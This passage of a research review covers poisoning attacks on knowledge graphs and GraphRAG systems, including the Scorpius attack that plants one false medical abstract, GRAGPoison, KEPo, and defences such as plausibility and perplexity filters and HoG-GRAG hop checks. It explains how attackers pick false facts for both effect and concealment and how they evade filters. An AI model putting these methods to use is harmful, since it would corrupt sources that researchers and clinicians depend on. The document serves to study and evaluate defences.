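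You and colleagues instead ask whether the model still works normally on other queries. This matters because owners often check a model by its overall accuracy, and a targeted attack that leaves accuracy unchanged will pass that check. But passing it doesn't mean the false fact would also pass a filter. A false fact stating that a person is married to the moon might leave overall accuracy unchanged too, and almost any filter would flag it.

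A third approach counts the changes. Memariani and colleagues assume that an attacker alters only a small share of the graph to avoid detection. But a small share can still be many facts, since 2% of the training facts in FB15K-237 is about 5,400, and even a single injected fact can be conspicuous if it is absurd.

Wang and colleagues report the share of false facts that particular detectors find. This definition is the easiest to test, but a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

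A more informative test of a ranking filter would fix the share of true facts the owner is prepared to lose, let the attacker choose facts with that filter in mind, and report the remaining harm. In the three-candidate example, the remaining harm would be 78% if the owner accepted losing 10% of the graph, and 22% if the owner accepted losing 40%. Reporting several such points would let owners of different graphs choose their own balance between lost facts and remaining harm, much as the ROC curve does for detection and false alarms.

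### Can any filter succeed using only the graph?

Attackers may always be able to choose typical falsehoods, and in at least some cases no filter using only the graph can separate these from typical truths. Suppose two new drugs have exactly the same links in a graph, but only the first treats a certain disease. The filter has the same information about both "treats" facts, so it has no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other, and a better embedding model would not change that.

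Exact twins are unusual among well-documented entities but much more likely among obscure ones, which may have only one or two links. Entities new to the graph have no links.

The same argument applies to groups of facts. Suppose that the graph offers identical evidence for 1,000 new facts, of which 990 are true and 10 are injected. A well-calibrated model gives each of them a probability of 99%. The number is accurate, but the filter can only accept all 1,000, including the injected facts, or reject all of them and lose 990 true ones. (It could also reject some at random, which would remove true and false facts in the same proportion.)

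However, this claim does not hold for every fact that looks typical. Two facts can have the same plausibility score and still differ in ways that the graph records. Five embedding models accepted the false statement about the MKRN3 gene and its protein, but a rule exposed it using two facts already in the graph. Similarly, if a graph correctly records where someone was born, a second birthplace contradicts the first no matter how plausible it is. The graph would not show which of the two was false, but the conflict would give a reviewer something to investigate.

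A graph-only filter cannot reject a falsehood when nothing in the graph counts against it. Memariani and colleagues make a related point when they say that their margin measures how strongly a model supports a fact and should not be read as an indicator of truth. The experiments described so far are consistent with this limit but do not prove that current detectors have reached it, since a filter that catches 20% of false facts may be missing evidence that the graph contains. Detecting falsehoods beyond the limit requires evidence from outside the graph.

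### What concealment costs the attacker

The best argument for keeping a filter despite this limit is that it forces the attacker to discard every candidate that scores badly, breaks a type rule or contradicts a recorded fact, including some that would have been the most effective. In a study of poisoned medical literature, described in the next section, the attack had to balance concealment against effect, so it scored candidate facts for both.

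The attack by Bhardwaj and colleagues pushes a true answer down the ranking by raising a decoy, a wrong answer to the same query. If the true fact is (s, r, o) and the decoy is d, the attack adds the reversed triple (d, r, s). Because DistMult gives a triple the same score in both directions, training on the reversed triple also raises the score of the decoy triple (s, r, d).

They tried several ways to choose the decoy. One was to take the wrong answer that ranked just below the true one. The true answers in the test all ranked in the top ten, so the added fact would score nearly as well as one the model already rated very plausible. Another was to choose an entity whose vector differed as much as possible from the right answer's, which would probably produce a much less plausible fact.

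On WN18RR, a graph of word relations, the plausible facts lowered DistMult's MRR for the target facts from 0.90 to 0.61 and the dissimilar ones lowered it to 0.57, so the plausible facts did 88% as much damage. On FB15K-237, the plausible facts lowered it from 0.61 to 0.53 and the dissimilar ones lowered it to 0.46, so the plausible facts did only about half as much damage.

These figures do not directly test a filter, because Bhardwaj and colleagues measured only the damage and did not report how plausible the added facts were. The attackers also had full knowledge of the model. But the comparison suggests that concealment reduces the attack's effect very little on one graph and by about half on the other.

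Adding a second check can weaken an attack without deleting much more of the graph. Suppose the owner in the three-candidate example keeps the 10% cut-off and adds a rule that happens to reject B. The attacker must then use C, which achieves 22% of the best effect, the same result as with the 40% cut-off. If the rule rejects only 1% of true facts, the owner loses at most about 11% of them instead of about 40%. The rule helps only if it covers the kind of fact the attacker needs, and an attacker who knows the rule can look for another candidate that satisfies it.

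## A test on medical literature: one false abstract among 3.8 million papers

Most of the attacks described so far add facts directly to a graph. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes Scorpius, an attack on the papers from which software builds a medical graph. (The lead author, Junwei Yang, is not the Yang whose group introduced DistMult.) Scorpius adds one false abstract to a collection of 3,818,528 real papers to make a chosen drug look like a treatment for a chosen disease. It balances the harm a false fact would do against how plausible the fact looks, and the researchers tested it against a filter.

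In the test scenario, the owner of a knowledge graph regularly updates it with new papers. Scientists use the graph to find drugs for a disease, and someone who wants to make a drug more popular publishes a false paper.

### The graph without a filter

The graph contains 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. The papers come from Medline, a database of biomedical research. Software finds the names in each abstract and works out the relation between two of them from the grammar of the sentence that contains both. If different sentences give the same pair different relations, the software keeps the most common one. One false sentence is therefore enough to set the relation for a pair that no real sentence connects.

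Yang and colleagues first checked whether extraction programs would accept false facts. They picked 2,000 pairs of a drug and a disease that the graph did not link, and gave four programs real abstracts crudely altered to connect them. Every program accepted at least 30% of the false links, and at least 20% even after the researchers replaced 60% of the words at random. A plagiarism checker would struggle to match such heavily altered text to its source, and the programs evidently accept links from abstracts that make no sense.

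The next test measured how much one false link in the graph could raise a drug's ranking. The researchers added a false link between each promoted drug and its target disease, then used DistMult, ConvE and ComplEx to rank all the drugs for that disease. Before the addition, 0.3% of the promoted drugs ranked first and 1.9% ranked in the top ten. Afterwards, 48.2% ranked first and 64.3% ranked in the top ten. ConvE changed less than the other two models, which the researchers attributed to the many parameters it shares across the graph.

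These results show the simplest form of the contamination problem, in which the models ranked a false fact that was in their training data. Even so, more than a third of the promoted drugs stayed outside the top ten.

Promoting a drug for every disease at once was harder. The researchers measured a drug's importance with PageRank, a method first developed for web pages. An entity scores well if important entities link to it, and each entity divides its importance equally among its outgoing links. The promoted drugs rose as the researchers added false facts, but the gain levelled off at about ten false facts. Of the ten drugs that rose most, four reached the top ten with only four false facts. The same few diseases kept appearing in the false facts, so an owner worried about this kind of attack could check new links to those diseases more closely.

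### Scoring candidates for effect and plausibility

According to the paper, a defender can often detect a false fact that links the drug directly to the disease, so Scorpius also considers other facts in their neighbourhood. It collects about 20 entities around the drug and 20 around the disease, and treats every possible link among them as a candidate. It then discards facts already in the graph and combinations of entity types and relation that never occur there.

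The paper's example involves pregabalin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, and pterygia, growths on the surface of the eye. The injected fact links pregabalin to the protein elastin. The abstract containing it is about plaque in the arteries of mice and never mentions the eye, so a reviewer searching new papers for false claims about eye treatments would not find it.

Scorpius gives each candidate two scores. The effect score, which the paper calls the poisonous score, estimates how much more plausible the target fact would become if the model trained on the candidate. Like CRIAGE, Scorpius estimates this from slopes and curvature instead of retraining the model. For a model with a single adjustable number, the formula is:

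effect = (slope of target's penalty × slope of candidate's penalty) / curvature of the total penalty

If the slopes are −2 and −3 and the curvature is 4, the effect score is (−2 × −3)/4 = 1.5. Both slopes are negative, so increasing the model's one adjustable number lowers both penalties, and training on the candidate also makes the target more plausible. If the slopes had opposite signs, the score would be negative, and injecting the candidate would make the target less plausible. A real model has many adjustable numbers, so the slopes become vectors and the curvature becomes a matrix.

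The concealing score is the embedding model's own plausibility score, which the attack computes with a model trained before the false fact enters the graph.

To combine the scores, Scorpius turns each set into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total for all candidates. It then multiplies each candidate's two probabilities:

(e^effect / Z₁) × (e^conceal / Z₂) = e^(effect + conceal) / (Z₁ × Z₂)

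Z₁ and Z₂ are the two totals. They are the same for every candidate, so they do not affect the order, and the candidate with the highest product is always the one with the highest sum of scores. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Candidate | Effect score | Concealing score | Sum | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0.011 |
| B | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.047 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.017 |

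The attack would inject B. However, adding the scores does not enforce a minimum plausibility. If A's effect score were 6 instead of 4, the attack would inject A despite its poor concealing score, and a filter might well catch it.

The balance between the two goals also depends on the scale of each score. If every effect score in the table were a tenth as large, the sums would be −0.6, 2.25 and 3.05, and the attack would inject C. The main text of the paper does not give the typical range of either score or compare Scorpius with a version that ignores concealment, so it is hard to tell how much the concealing score contributed to the results.

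A candidate could also get a high concealing score just because facts with its relation tend to have high scores. A filter with a separate cut-off for each relation might catch it.

Some of the "false" facts may have been true, as in the study of stolen graphs, because Scorpius excludes only facts already in the graph. Even then, the abstract would describe research that never took place.

### When the attacker knows the filter

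The paper also describes an attacker who knows which facts the filter would reject. This attacker sets the probability of each of those facts to zero and injects the best remaining one. In the table, if the filter rejected B, the attacker would inject C.

As in the earlier three-candidate example, the detection rate is then a poor measure of the filter, because it is zero by design as long as the filter gives the same verdict before and after the fact enters the graph. But Yang and colleagues did measure the drugs' ranks after filtering, which gives some idea of the remaining harm.

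The paper is not entirely clear about which attacker produced its main results. The methods section describes the final choice of fact using the rule for an attacker who knows the filter. But the discussion says the filter effectively identified malicious links at its strictest setting, which is odd if the attacker had already discarded every link the filter would reject. The results are more reassuring if the attacker knew the filter, because a small rise in a drug's rank then means that few harmful facts could pass. Otherwise, a small rise may only mean that the filter caught facts a better-informed attacker would have avoided.

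### Results at three defence levels

The default defence, which the paper calls the link-faithfulness defender, checks whether the facts extracted from papers are valid. Its exact rule and cut-offs are in the supplement. The main text states only that a higher defence level classifies a larger proportion of links as malicious and excludes them before the model ranks any drugs, so the low, medium and high levels cannot be converted into percentages of the graph. The main text also does not specify whether the defender uses the same plausibility score as the attack, as the filter in the ROAR tests did.

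For the main test, the researchers took the 80 drugs that Medline mentions most often and paired each with five random diseases, for 400 targets. For each target, they added one false abstract to the collection, rebuilt the graph, applied the filter and compared the drug's rank before and after the attack.

The promoted drugs rose substantially at the low level (p < 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶) and the medium level (p < 2 × 10⁻³²). The improvement at the high level was less prominent. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the attack had no effect. Values this small leave no real doubt that the ranks changed, but they do not measure how far the drugs rose. The paper shows that distance in plots and does not state a typical rank for each level.

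The researchers compared Scorpius, which writes the chosen fact into an abstract, with inserting the fact directly into the graph. They regard direct insertion as an upper bound on what any abstract could achieve. With a single target disease, Scorpius did not do substantially worse than direct insertion. The gap was wider when the goal was to promote a drug for all diseases.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the high defence level also misclassifies many real links as malicious and makes the model's predictions worse. They do not report in the main text how many real links it removes, but a rough calculation suggests the number is large. The graph has 59,927 entities with about ten links each, and every link joins two entities, so there are about 300,000 links. Each test for a single target added one false link, so a filter with a false alarm rate of only 1% would remove about 3,000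 real links to catch at most one injected fact.

The researchers plan to improve the filter with a supervised classifier. The classifier could reduce the false alarms but, like MAKGED, it would need labelled errors for training.

### What the 71.3% covers

The study's best-known result is that one false abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The graph contains 16,468 drugs, so a drug in the top 1,000 is already in the top 6% for a disease. The 71.3% figure probably describes only pairs that started in the top 1,000. In the test without a filter, only 64.3% of promoted drugs reached the top ten, even though the researchers had added the link between the drug and the disease directly.

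The main text does not specify which defence level the 71.3% applies to. It is probably not the high level, where the attack achieved much less, so the figure should not be read as the share of attacks that would defeat a strict filter.

However, the test used the 80 most common drugs, and the paper found that rarer drugs are easier to promote. The figure may therefore understate the risk for drugs that few papers mention.

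### GPT-4 and human readers as a defence

In the second defence, GPT-4 reads each abstract and tries to filter out harmful papers without using the graph. It could not effectively distinguish the false abstracts from real ones, and 78.2% of the false abstracts passed its strict setting.

The main text does not give the false alarm rate at that setting. If GPT-4 also rejected 21.8% of real papers, it would be doing no better than chance. Even at a false alarm rate of 5%, it would reject about 191,000 of the 3.8 million real papers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better. But when an abstract describes a believable experiment that nobody carried out, any model given only that abstract has little evidence that it is false.

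Human evaluators could not easily tell Scorpius abstracts from manually written ones either. The paper treats the abstracts' low perplexity as further evidence that people cannot detect them efficiently. This evidence is weaker because a sentence with predictable wording can still contain an obvious medical error.

The human test also measures how well people identify machine-written text, which is a different problem from the defender's task of finding false claims. Even a reviewer who identified machine-written text perfectly would not know which claims were false, because an honest scientist may use a language model to polish an abstract and a dishonest one can write a false abstract by hand.

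### Preprints and peer review

A preprint is a paper posted online before other scientists have reviewed it. Many programs that build medical graphs include preprints, so an attacker can easily insert false facts by posting one. Yang and colleagues therefore compared a graph built from preprints with one built from peer-reviewed papers.

They built the first graph, which had 15,142 entities, from papers posted in 2022 on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. They then removed entities from the Medline graph until it was the same size, starting with those that did not occur in the bioRxiv graph. When the attack promoted a drug for one disease, the bioRxiv graph was more vulnerable than the Medline graph at all three defence levels. When the attack promoted a drug for all diseases, the bioRxiv graph was more vulnerable only at the low level.

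The researchers attribute the difference to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. However, they added the false abstracts to both collections themselves, so the experiment tested how well each graph resisted a false fact already inside it, not whether peer reviewers would reject a false abstract.

Another possible explanation is that the Medline graph was more densely connected. It had the same number of entities as the preprint graph, but not necessarily the same number of links, since it drew on millions of papers rather than a single year of preprints. An entity with many true links is harder to move with one false link, whether or not anyone reviewed the papers behind those links. Isolating the effect of quality would have required matching the number of links per entity as well.

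Evidence from outside the study suggests that peer review can miss false information. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that an audit in *The Lancet* searched millions of biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 references to nonexistent research, spread over nearly 3,000 papers. An AI program also inserted a false reference into a paper by the audit's lead author, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, and several rounds of peer review missed it before an editor noticed. Most such references are presumably accidents, and a false reference is not the same as a false finding, but reviewers could have checked a reference much more easily than a laboratory result.

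Fraudulent papers can also become influential. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports on an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, a business that produces fraudulent research for sale. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers. A graph builder that accepts papers because respectable documents cite them could therefore admit false facts.

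In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented a skin condition, "bixonimania", and posted two fake studies of it to a preprint server, as Tangermann describes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Within weeks, chatbots including Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, and peer-reviewed papers later cited the studies. The studies contained references to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, so a careful reader should have noticed they were fake.

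The experiment makes the first step of the Scorpius attack more believable, since two deliberately ridiculous preprints were enough to get a false medical claim into circulation. It does not show that Scorpius would work in practice, because it did not involve a knowledge graph or a plausibility filter. Counting sources could also mislead, since after the later citations a program could have found the disease in several papers, some of them peer-reviewed, although every mention went back to the same two fakes.

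### Graph size and rare drugs

Scorpius was less effective on larger graphs. The researchers compared graphs of 20,000 to 60,000 entities and chose drugs with the same starting rank for each size, so that the targets were equally hard to promote at the outset.

However, the smaller graphs also contained a different mix of entities, because the researchers removed those with the fewest links but kept all 16,468 drugs. More than 80% of the entities in the smallest graph were therefore drugs, and most of the genes and diseases that normally connect them were missing. With so few other links constraining a drug's vector, one false fact could have had an unusually large effect. The result does not show that a naturally small graph, such as a well-documented collection of facts about one disease, would be equally vulnerable.

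The researchers also enlarged the Medline graph with links from PrimeKG, a biomedical graph with ten types of entity. The combined graph, with 120,000 entities, resisted the attack better than the original, but the promoted drugs still rose clearly at the low defence level (p < 8 × 10⁻⁶⁷). Merging graphs this way might give an owner some protection, provided the second graph does not depend on the same poisoned papers.

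Rare drugs were easier to promote than common ones. A well-known drug may have hundreds of links, and training has to find a vector that fits them all. If a drug has only two links, adding a third can move its vector a long way. The researchers also simulated new drugs by deleting all of a drug's links before the attack, and these were more vulnerable than common drugs. Before the attack, the model's only information about such a drug comes from negative sampling.

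Embedding models tend to give poor scores to true facts about obscure entities, so a stricter cut-off for rare drugs would remove many true facts, while a more lenient one would give the attacker the easiest targets. Doctors and researchers also need up-to-date information most for new drugs. The owner of a filter could send every new fact about a rare or new drug to a human reviewer, which would probably be affordable because there are few such facts per drug.

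The researchers expect emerging topics, such as COVID-19 when it was new, to attract attackers because so many people look for information about them. They could not test this because neither the attack nor the filter uses publication dates. A filter that used dates could, for example, hold back a surprising claim until other laboratories had published on the same question.

### Use in practice and later work

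Yang and colleagues warn that poisoned graphs could affect real drug research, and they name several systems that rely on biomedical graphs. These include KG-Predict, which infers new links between drugs and diseases from a graph built from the literature, and Standigm ASK, which researchers have used to search for drugs against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The study did not attack either system. Researchers would normally investigate a highly ranked drug further, and laboratory tests could show that it does not work. The more certain harm is wasted time and money, although a doctor who took an answer directly from a graph would not have the protection of those tests.

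No one appears to have independently replicated the Scorpius results. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) summarises the study but does not repeat its tests. The review describes the abstracts as plausible "hallucinated" text and discusses the study alongside work on language models that make mistakes. That classification obscures the fact most relevant to a filter, which is that Scorpius chooses its false facts for their effect and plausibility, whereas ordinary hallucinations are accidental.

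*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, May 2026) tested a different attack on a graph of software code with 42 million entities, which a company was already using in production. AI agents look up facts in this graph while they work. In six attack scenarios, agents reasoned correctly from false facts and so reached false conclusions. The graph was about 700 times as large as the Medline graph, so size alone evidently does not protect a graph when a program reads its facts directly.

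The attacker in that study corrupts the graph itself, so the owner of a code graph can presumably remove the false facts by rebuilding it from the original code. Scorpius instead corrupts the literature behind the graph. Rebuilding a medical graph from the same papers would bring the injected fact back, because the false abstract would still be among them.

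## Checking the graph when a question is asked: contradictions in GraphRAG systems

A ranking filter checks every fact in a graph before anyone asks a question. A defender can instead wait for a question and check only the facts the system retrieves to answer it. There are far fewer of these, and they should fit together into a single answer. If the check wrongly rejects a fact, that fact stays in the graph, so the mistake affects only one answer. Researchers have developed such checks for GraphRAG systems.

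### From text to graph to answer

Microsoft's GraphRAG is the best-known system of this kind. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, describe how it works:

1. The program splits the documents into short passages.
2. A language model reads each passage and writes out its entities and relations as a small graph.
3. The program merges the small graphs, so that mentions of the same entity in different passages become one node.
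4. It divides the merged graph into communities (groups of closely linked entities), and a language model summarises each one.
5. When a user asks a question, the program retrieves the relevant material and a language model writes an answer from it.

Global search answers broad questions using the community summaries. Local search answers specific questions and also uses relevant entities, relations and passages. A false sentence in a document can therefore reach the answer as a link in the graph, as part of a summary or in its original wording. None of the five steps checks the sentence against anything outside the documents.

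The graph provides some accidental protection. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PoisonedRAG, an older attack on systems that search plain text, with four sets of questions. The attack succeeded on 69.5% to 97.4% of questions with plain-text search, but on only 57.6% to 68.4% with GraphRAG. The researchers give two reasons. The extraction model may leave out a claim that conflicts with accurate text in the same passage, and retrieval favours entities with many links, which a newly planted entity lacks.

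### Attacks on the graph and the defences tried against them

Liang and colleagues' GRAGPoison attack on GraphRAG replaces a fact that several questions depend on. Questions about how to detect the Stuxnet malware and how to stop it both depend on which technique Stuxnet uses, so a single false claim about the technique can make both answers wrong. The attack succeeded on 75.8% to 96.4% of targeted questions, and on up to 98.4% with a smaller version of the system. Making the document collection four times larger lowered the attack's success rate only from 92.5% to 89.2%.

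Most of the defences Liang and colleagues tried had little effect. Rewording the question lowered the attacks' success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, because the system looks up the same entities however the question is phrased. Letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8 points. They also generated three answers to each question and looked for inconsistent reasoning, which stopped about 10% of attacks on geographical and medical questions but did not work on cybersecurity questions.

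Labelling each passage with a trust rating did much better, cutting the attacks' success rate from 89.2% to 45.7% on one set of questions. However, the researchers themselves gave the questionable sources the lower rating, whereas the owner of a real system would first have to work out which sources deserved it.

In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) invent a history that leads from a real fact to a false one, so the model may treat the false one as an update rather than a contradiction. On average, their attack succeeded on 72.2% of questions with local search and 31.7% with global search, compared with 53.8% and 10.7% for GRAGPoison in the same tests.

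None of the three defences tested with global search lowered the attack's success rate by more than 0.6 points. One reworded the question, one told the model to ignore instructions in the retrieved text, and one scanned that text for suspicious phrases such as commands. These defences were a poor match for the attack, since a well-written false statement of fact need not contain any commands.

The attacks tested by Wen and colleagues edit a few words in existing documents instead of adding new documents. One attack, which changes the answers to chosen questions, succeeded 91.3% of the time on average across three texts, and 93.1% on the text where it worked best. Wen and colleagues emphasise that changing as few as 48 words was enough in a text of 94,496 words, but the average for that text was 155.

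Their other attack obscures the wording that shows when two passages are about the same entity. Changing 60 words in a 134,072-word article lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's GraphRAG from 95% to 50%. With only 20 to 30 questions per text, that is a difference of roughly 9 to 14 answers. The new graph kept only 28% of the original links. Some of that change may be ordinary variation, since a language model can extract different links each time it reads a text. The comparison did not include a second graph built from the unedited article.

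The best detector Wen and colleagues tried was a language model that classified passages as clean or poisoned. It caught 12% of the passages edited by the first attack and 10% of those edited by the second, and at least 86% of the passages it flagged were clean. Another defence measured how close in meaning each edited passage was to the original, and caught 6%. That defence requires the original passages, and a defender who had them could find every edit with an ordinary file comparison.

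Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, attacked systems that retrieve facts from an existing graph, Freebase, so the attack involved no documents. They added at most 20 false triples per question to a part of the graph that held about 4,200 triples on average. The share of questions for which one system, RoG, gave exactly the right list of answers fell from 45.8% to 8.9%. Adding random triples lowered it only to 40.9%.

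RoG still found most of the right answers after the attack, but mixed them with false ones. Its recall fell from 76.1% to 63.9%, and its precision from 74.0% to 34.2%. The researchers did not test a dedicated defence, but GCR, one of the four systems they compared, was much more robust. The share of its answer lists that were exactly right fell only from 44.3% to 34.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may be because GCR uses a specialised model to propose candidate answers and a general-purpose model to make the final choice.

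### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter removes passages whose wording a language model predicts poorly. If the model gives a passage of n tokens (words or parts of words) the probability p, the passage's perplexity is p^(−1/n). For example, if the model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.1, their joint probability is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10. If each had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2.

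The filter has done badly in every test on GraphRAG. Against GRAGPoison, its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, when GPT-4o wrote the false text, and 0.68 when a smaller model did. Even with the smaller model, catching 80% of the false text meant flagging 60% of the clean text. In a later study, *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (2026), Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha measured AUCs of 0.54 and 0.64 on two sets of questions. Wen and colleagues found that the filter caught at most 6% of the edited passages.

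Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that a false statement can look predictable, as measured by its perplexity given the true facts a model has already read. Suppose a false statement would have a perplexity of 10 on its own, and the attacker puts a linking passage of the same length, with a perplexity of 5, in front of it. If the link makes the false statement almost certain to come next, the two together have a perplexity of about √5, or 2.2. The argument assumes that near-certainty, and none of the three defences they tested was a perplexity filter. But a plausibility score has a similar weakness, because typical statements also score well on it.

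### How HoG-GRAG checks each hop

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues therefore check whether the retrieved facts form a consistent chain. Their system, HoG-GRAG, sits between retrieval and the language model that writes the answer. It splits a question into smaller ones, called hops, each using the answer to the previous one. A small language model answers each hop using only the retrieved facts, and lists every candidate it finds. HoG-GRAG flags a hop with no answer (a hop failure) or more than one (a hop ambiguity).

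In the paper's example, the correct answer to the first hop is Wisconsin. Suppose the full question asks who governs the state where a certain company has its headquarters. Three things can happen:

- With clean facts, the first hop gives Wisconsin and the second gives its governor. Each hop has one answer, so HoG-GRAG does not flag the question.
- If a false fact puts the headquarters in Michigan, the second hop asks for Michigan's governor. The retrieved facts are about Wisconsin and do not include one, so the hop fails.
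- If a false fact names a second governor of Wisconsin, the second hop has two answers and is ambiguous.

HoG-GRAG then tries to repair the retrieved part of the graph:

1. It answers the hops in order. If a hop has several candidates, it takes the first and saves the others.
2. If the retrieved facts contain no answer, it puts the same question to the whole graph and adds the supporting facts it finds.
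3. If the whole graph has no answer either, it goes back to the latest saved candidate. If there is none, it goes back one hop and looks that up again in the whole graph.
4. If the last hop has several answers, it chooses the one whose evidence overlaps most with the evidence for earlier hops.
5. It gives the answering model only the facts that support the finished chain.

When the first hop gives Michigan, the program searches the whole graph for Michigan's governor. If it finds nothing, it returns to the first hop and can recover Wisconsin, because the attacker added a false fact without removing the true one. But if the graph names Michigan's governor, as a large graph of general knowledge probably would, step 2 accepts that answer and the repair completes the false chain. The repair therefore works best when the whole graph, and not only the retrieved part, lacks the facts to complete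 the false chain.

The last step can also go wrong. For one test question about when a cricket ground opened, the graph contained both the correct year, 1857, and a false one, 1860. The evidence for each year overlapped equally with the earlier hop, so the program broke the tie arbitrarily and chose 1860.

### Results

The researchers tested HoG-GRAG with two systems and two sets of questions, using false text modelled on GRAGPoison. Each test had 300 poisoned questions and 300 clean ones.

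| System | Questions | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct answers recovered, flagged questions | Correct answers recovered, all poisoned questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG | MuSiQue | 82.67% | 7.67% | 72.58% | 60.0% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | HotpotQA | 79.67% | 6.33% | 84.52% | 67.3% |
| LightRAG | MuSiQue | 77.33% | 9.33% | 69.83% | 54.0% |
| LightRAG | HotpotQA | 70.67% | 8.00% | 61.32% | 43.3% |

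The paper describes its recovery rates of 61.32% to 84.52% as covering the poisoned questions, but the arithmetic shows that they cover only the flagged ones. In the first row, HoG-GRAG flagged 248 of the 300 questions. The reported rate of 72.58% matches 180 out of 248, but no whole number out of 300. The other rows fit the same pattern. The last column uses all 300 questions and gives the share of attacks that the whole system undid.

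Even these lower figures are much better than those of the simpler defences in the same study. After rewording, 90.3% to 100% of the attacks still succeeded, and 96.3% to 100% succeeded when the model could use its own knowledge. Hop failures accounted for 71% to 84% of the detections.

False alarms do little harm because a flagged question goes to repair. The system had previously answered all the clean questions correctly, and it still got 97.7% to 99.0% of them right. But as with ranking filters, most flags are false alarms when attacks are rare. If 1% of questions were poisoned, only about one in eleven flagged questions would be poisoned. The check adds three or four calls to a small language model per question.

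### Questions and attacks outside the test

The clean questions were easier than those a real system receives, because the researchers kept only questions that the system had answered correctly. Graphs have gaps, and a missing true fact can cause a hop failure just as a false fact can. Many questions also have several right answers, including nearly half of those in WebQSP, one of the two question sets that Zhao and colleagues used. HoG-GRAG would treat two correct answers to a hop as a sign of poisoning. The false alarm rate could therefore be well above 9.33% in practice.

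The researchers also selected the poisoned questions, keeping only those for which the attack had produced a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to test repair, but the results do not cover failed attacks. In those cases, the system may have retrieved the true fact alongside the false one, which would make an ambiguity more likely, so the detection rate for all attempted attacks could be different.

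Every question had two hops, and the datasets supplied the correct way to split it. A live system would have to split questions itself and would sometimes get the split wrong. Longer chains offer more chances to notice a contradiction, but also more chances of a false alarm. If each hop independently had a 4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 8% for two hops and 15% for four. One-hop questions, which make up about 65% of WebQSP, have no later hop that could expose a false answer.

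Repair also depends on the true facts remaining in the graph. That assumption is reasonable if an attacker can only add text, but the word edits by Wen and colleagues can remove links by changing what the extraction program finds. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) tested attackers with greater access to the system and found that removing the triples that connect parts of a chain consistently reduced retrieval of supporting facts. The paper suggests keeping alternative paths to the same evidence, but has not tested this against adaptive attackers.

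The most serious gap is that no attacker in the test adapted to HoG-GRAG. Two of its failures reported in the paper show what such an attacker would aim for. One question asked which conference a former basketball player's college team competes in. The first hop correctly gave the University of Texas, but the only conference among the retrieved facts was the false one, the Mid-American Conference. On another question, the first hop gave the wrong bowl game, and the second hop found a stadium for that game. Each hop had exactly one answer, so HoG-GRAG flagged neither question.

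The check missed 17% to 29% of the successful attacks in the test, even though the attacker made no attempt to evade it. An attacker who chose false facts that form a consistent chain would presumably do better, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Training the model to resist false facts

Fei, Fei and colleagues, in *Poster* (2026), did consider adaptive attackers. Their DMI-RAG system trains the answering model to cope with a corrupted graph instead of filtering the facts it receives. One model makes harmless changes to parts of a graph, a second makes changes that are as misleading as possible, and the answering model learns to tell the two kinds of change apart. As the answering model improves, the second model has to produce more convincing corruptions.

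The researchers then corrupted 30% of the links in a graph, in equal shares of added links, deleted links and changed relations. Their method's share of exactly right answers fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, a relative drop of 13.9%. The best competing method fell from 43.1% to 30.2%, a relative drop of 29.9%. This is a large improvement, but coping with corruption in nearly a third of a graph is a different problem from resisting a few false facts aimed at one question.

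The adaptive attackers knew how DMI-RAG worked. One targeted the part of its training concerned with meaning, another could make only changes of limited size, and a third attacked meaning and structure together. Fei and colleagues report that the first attack had a detection rate of 100%, and that the combined attack was at least as easy to detect as random corruption. They attribute this to the two parts of the training, since a change that gets past one tends to be detected through the other.

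These results are hard to interpret because the poster does not define a detection for a system that trains a model rather than flagging facts. It also omits the false alarm rate and the share of correct answers under each adaptive attack. The experiment is therefore an encouraging start, but it is weaker evidence than the results for ordinary corruption.

### Defences that work by refusing to answer

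*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, the November 2026 study of UK building rules whose table of official values came up earlier, reports a more detailed test. It used 150 questions and counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value and omitted the correct one. Poisoned text aimed at ordinary passage retrieval succeeded on 33 questions. A graph attack adapted from GRAGPoison succeeded on 22, or 15%, far below the rates in the original GRAGPoison paper. The stricter scoring, the different documents and the changes to the attack may all have contributed to the lower rate.

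The defence had three layers. One favoured passages from approved documents, one compared links with the table of official values, and one checked whether each sentence of the answer followed from the evidence it cited. With all three switched on, no attack succeeded. But whenever the answer check was on, the system refused to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main tests, the answer check never identified a contradiction, only answers it could not confirm.

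Attackers who adapted to each layer gained nothing against the full defence. But a system that refuses most questions is also hard to deceive, so a low attack success rate is informative only alongside the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean questions.

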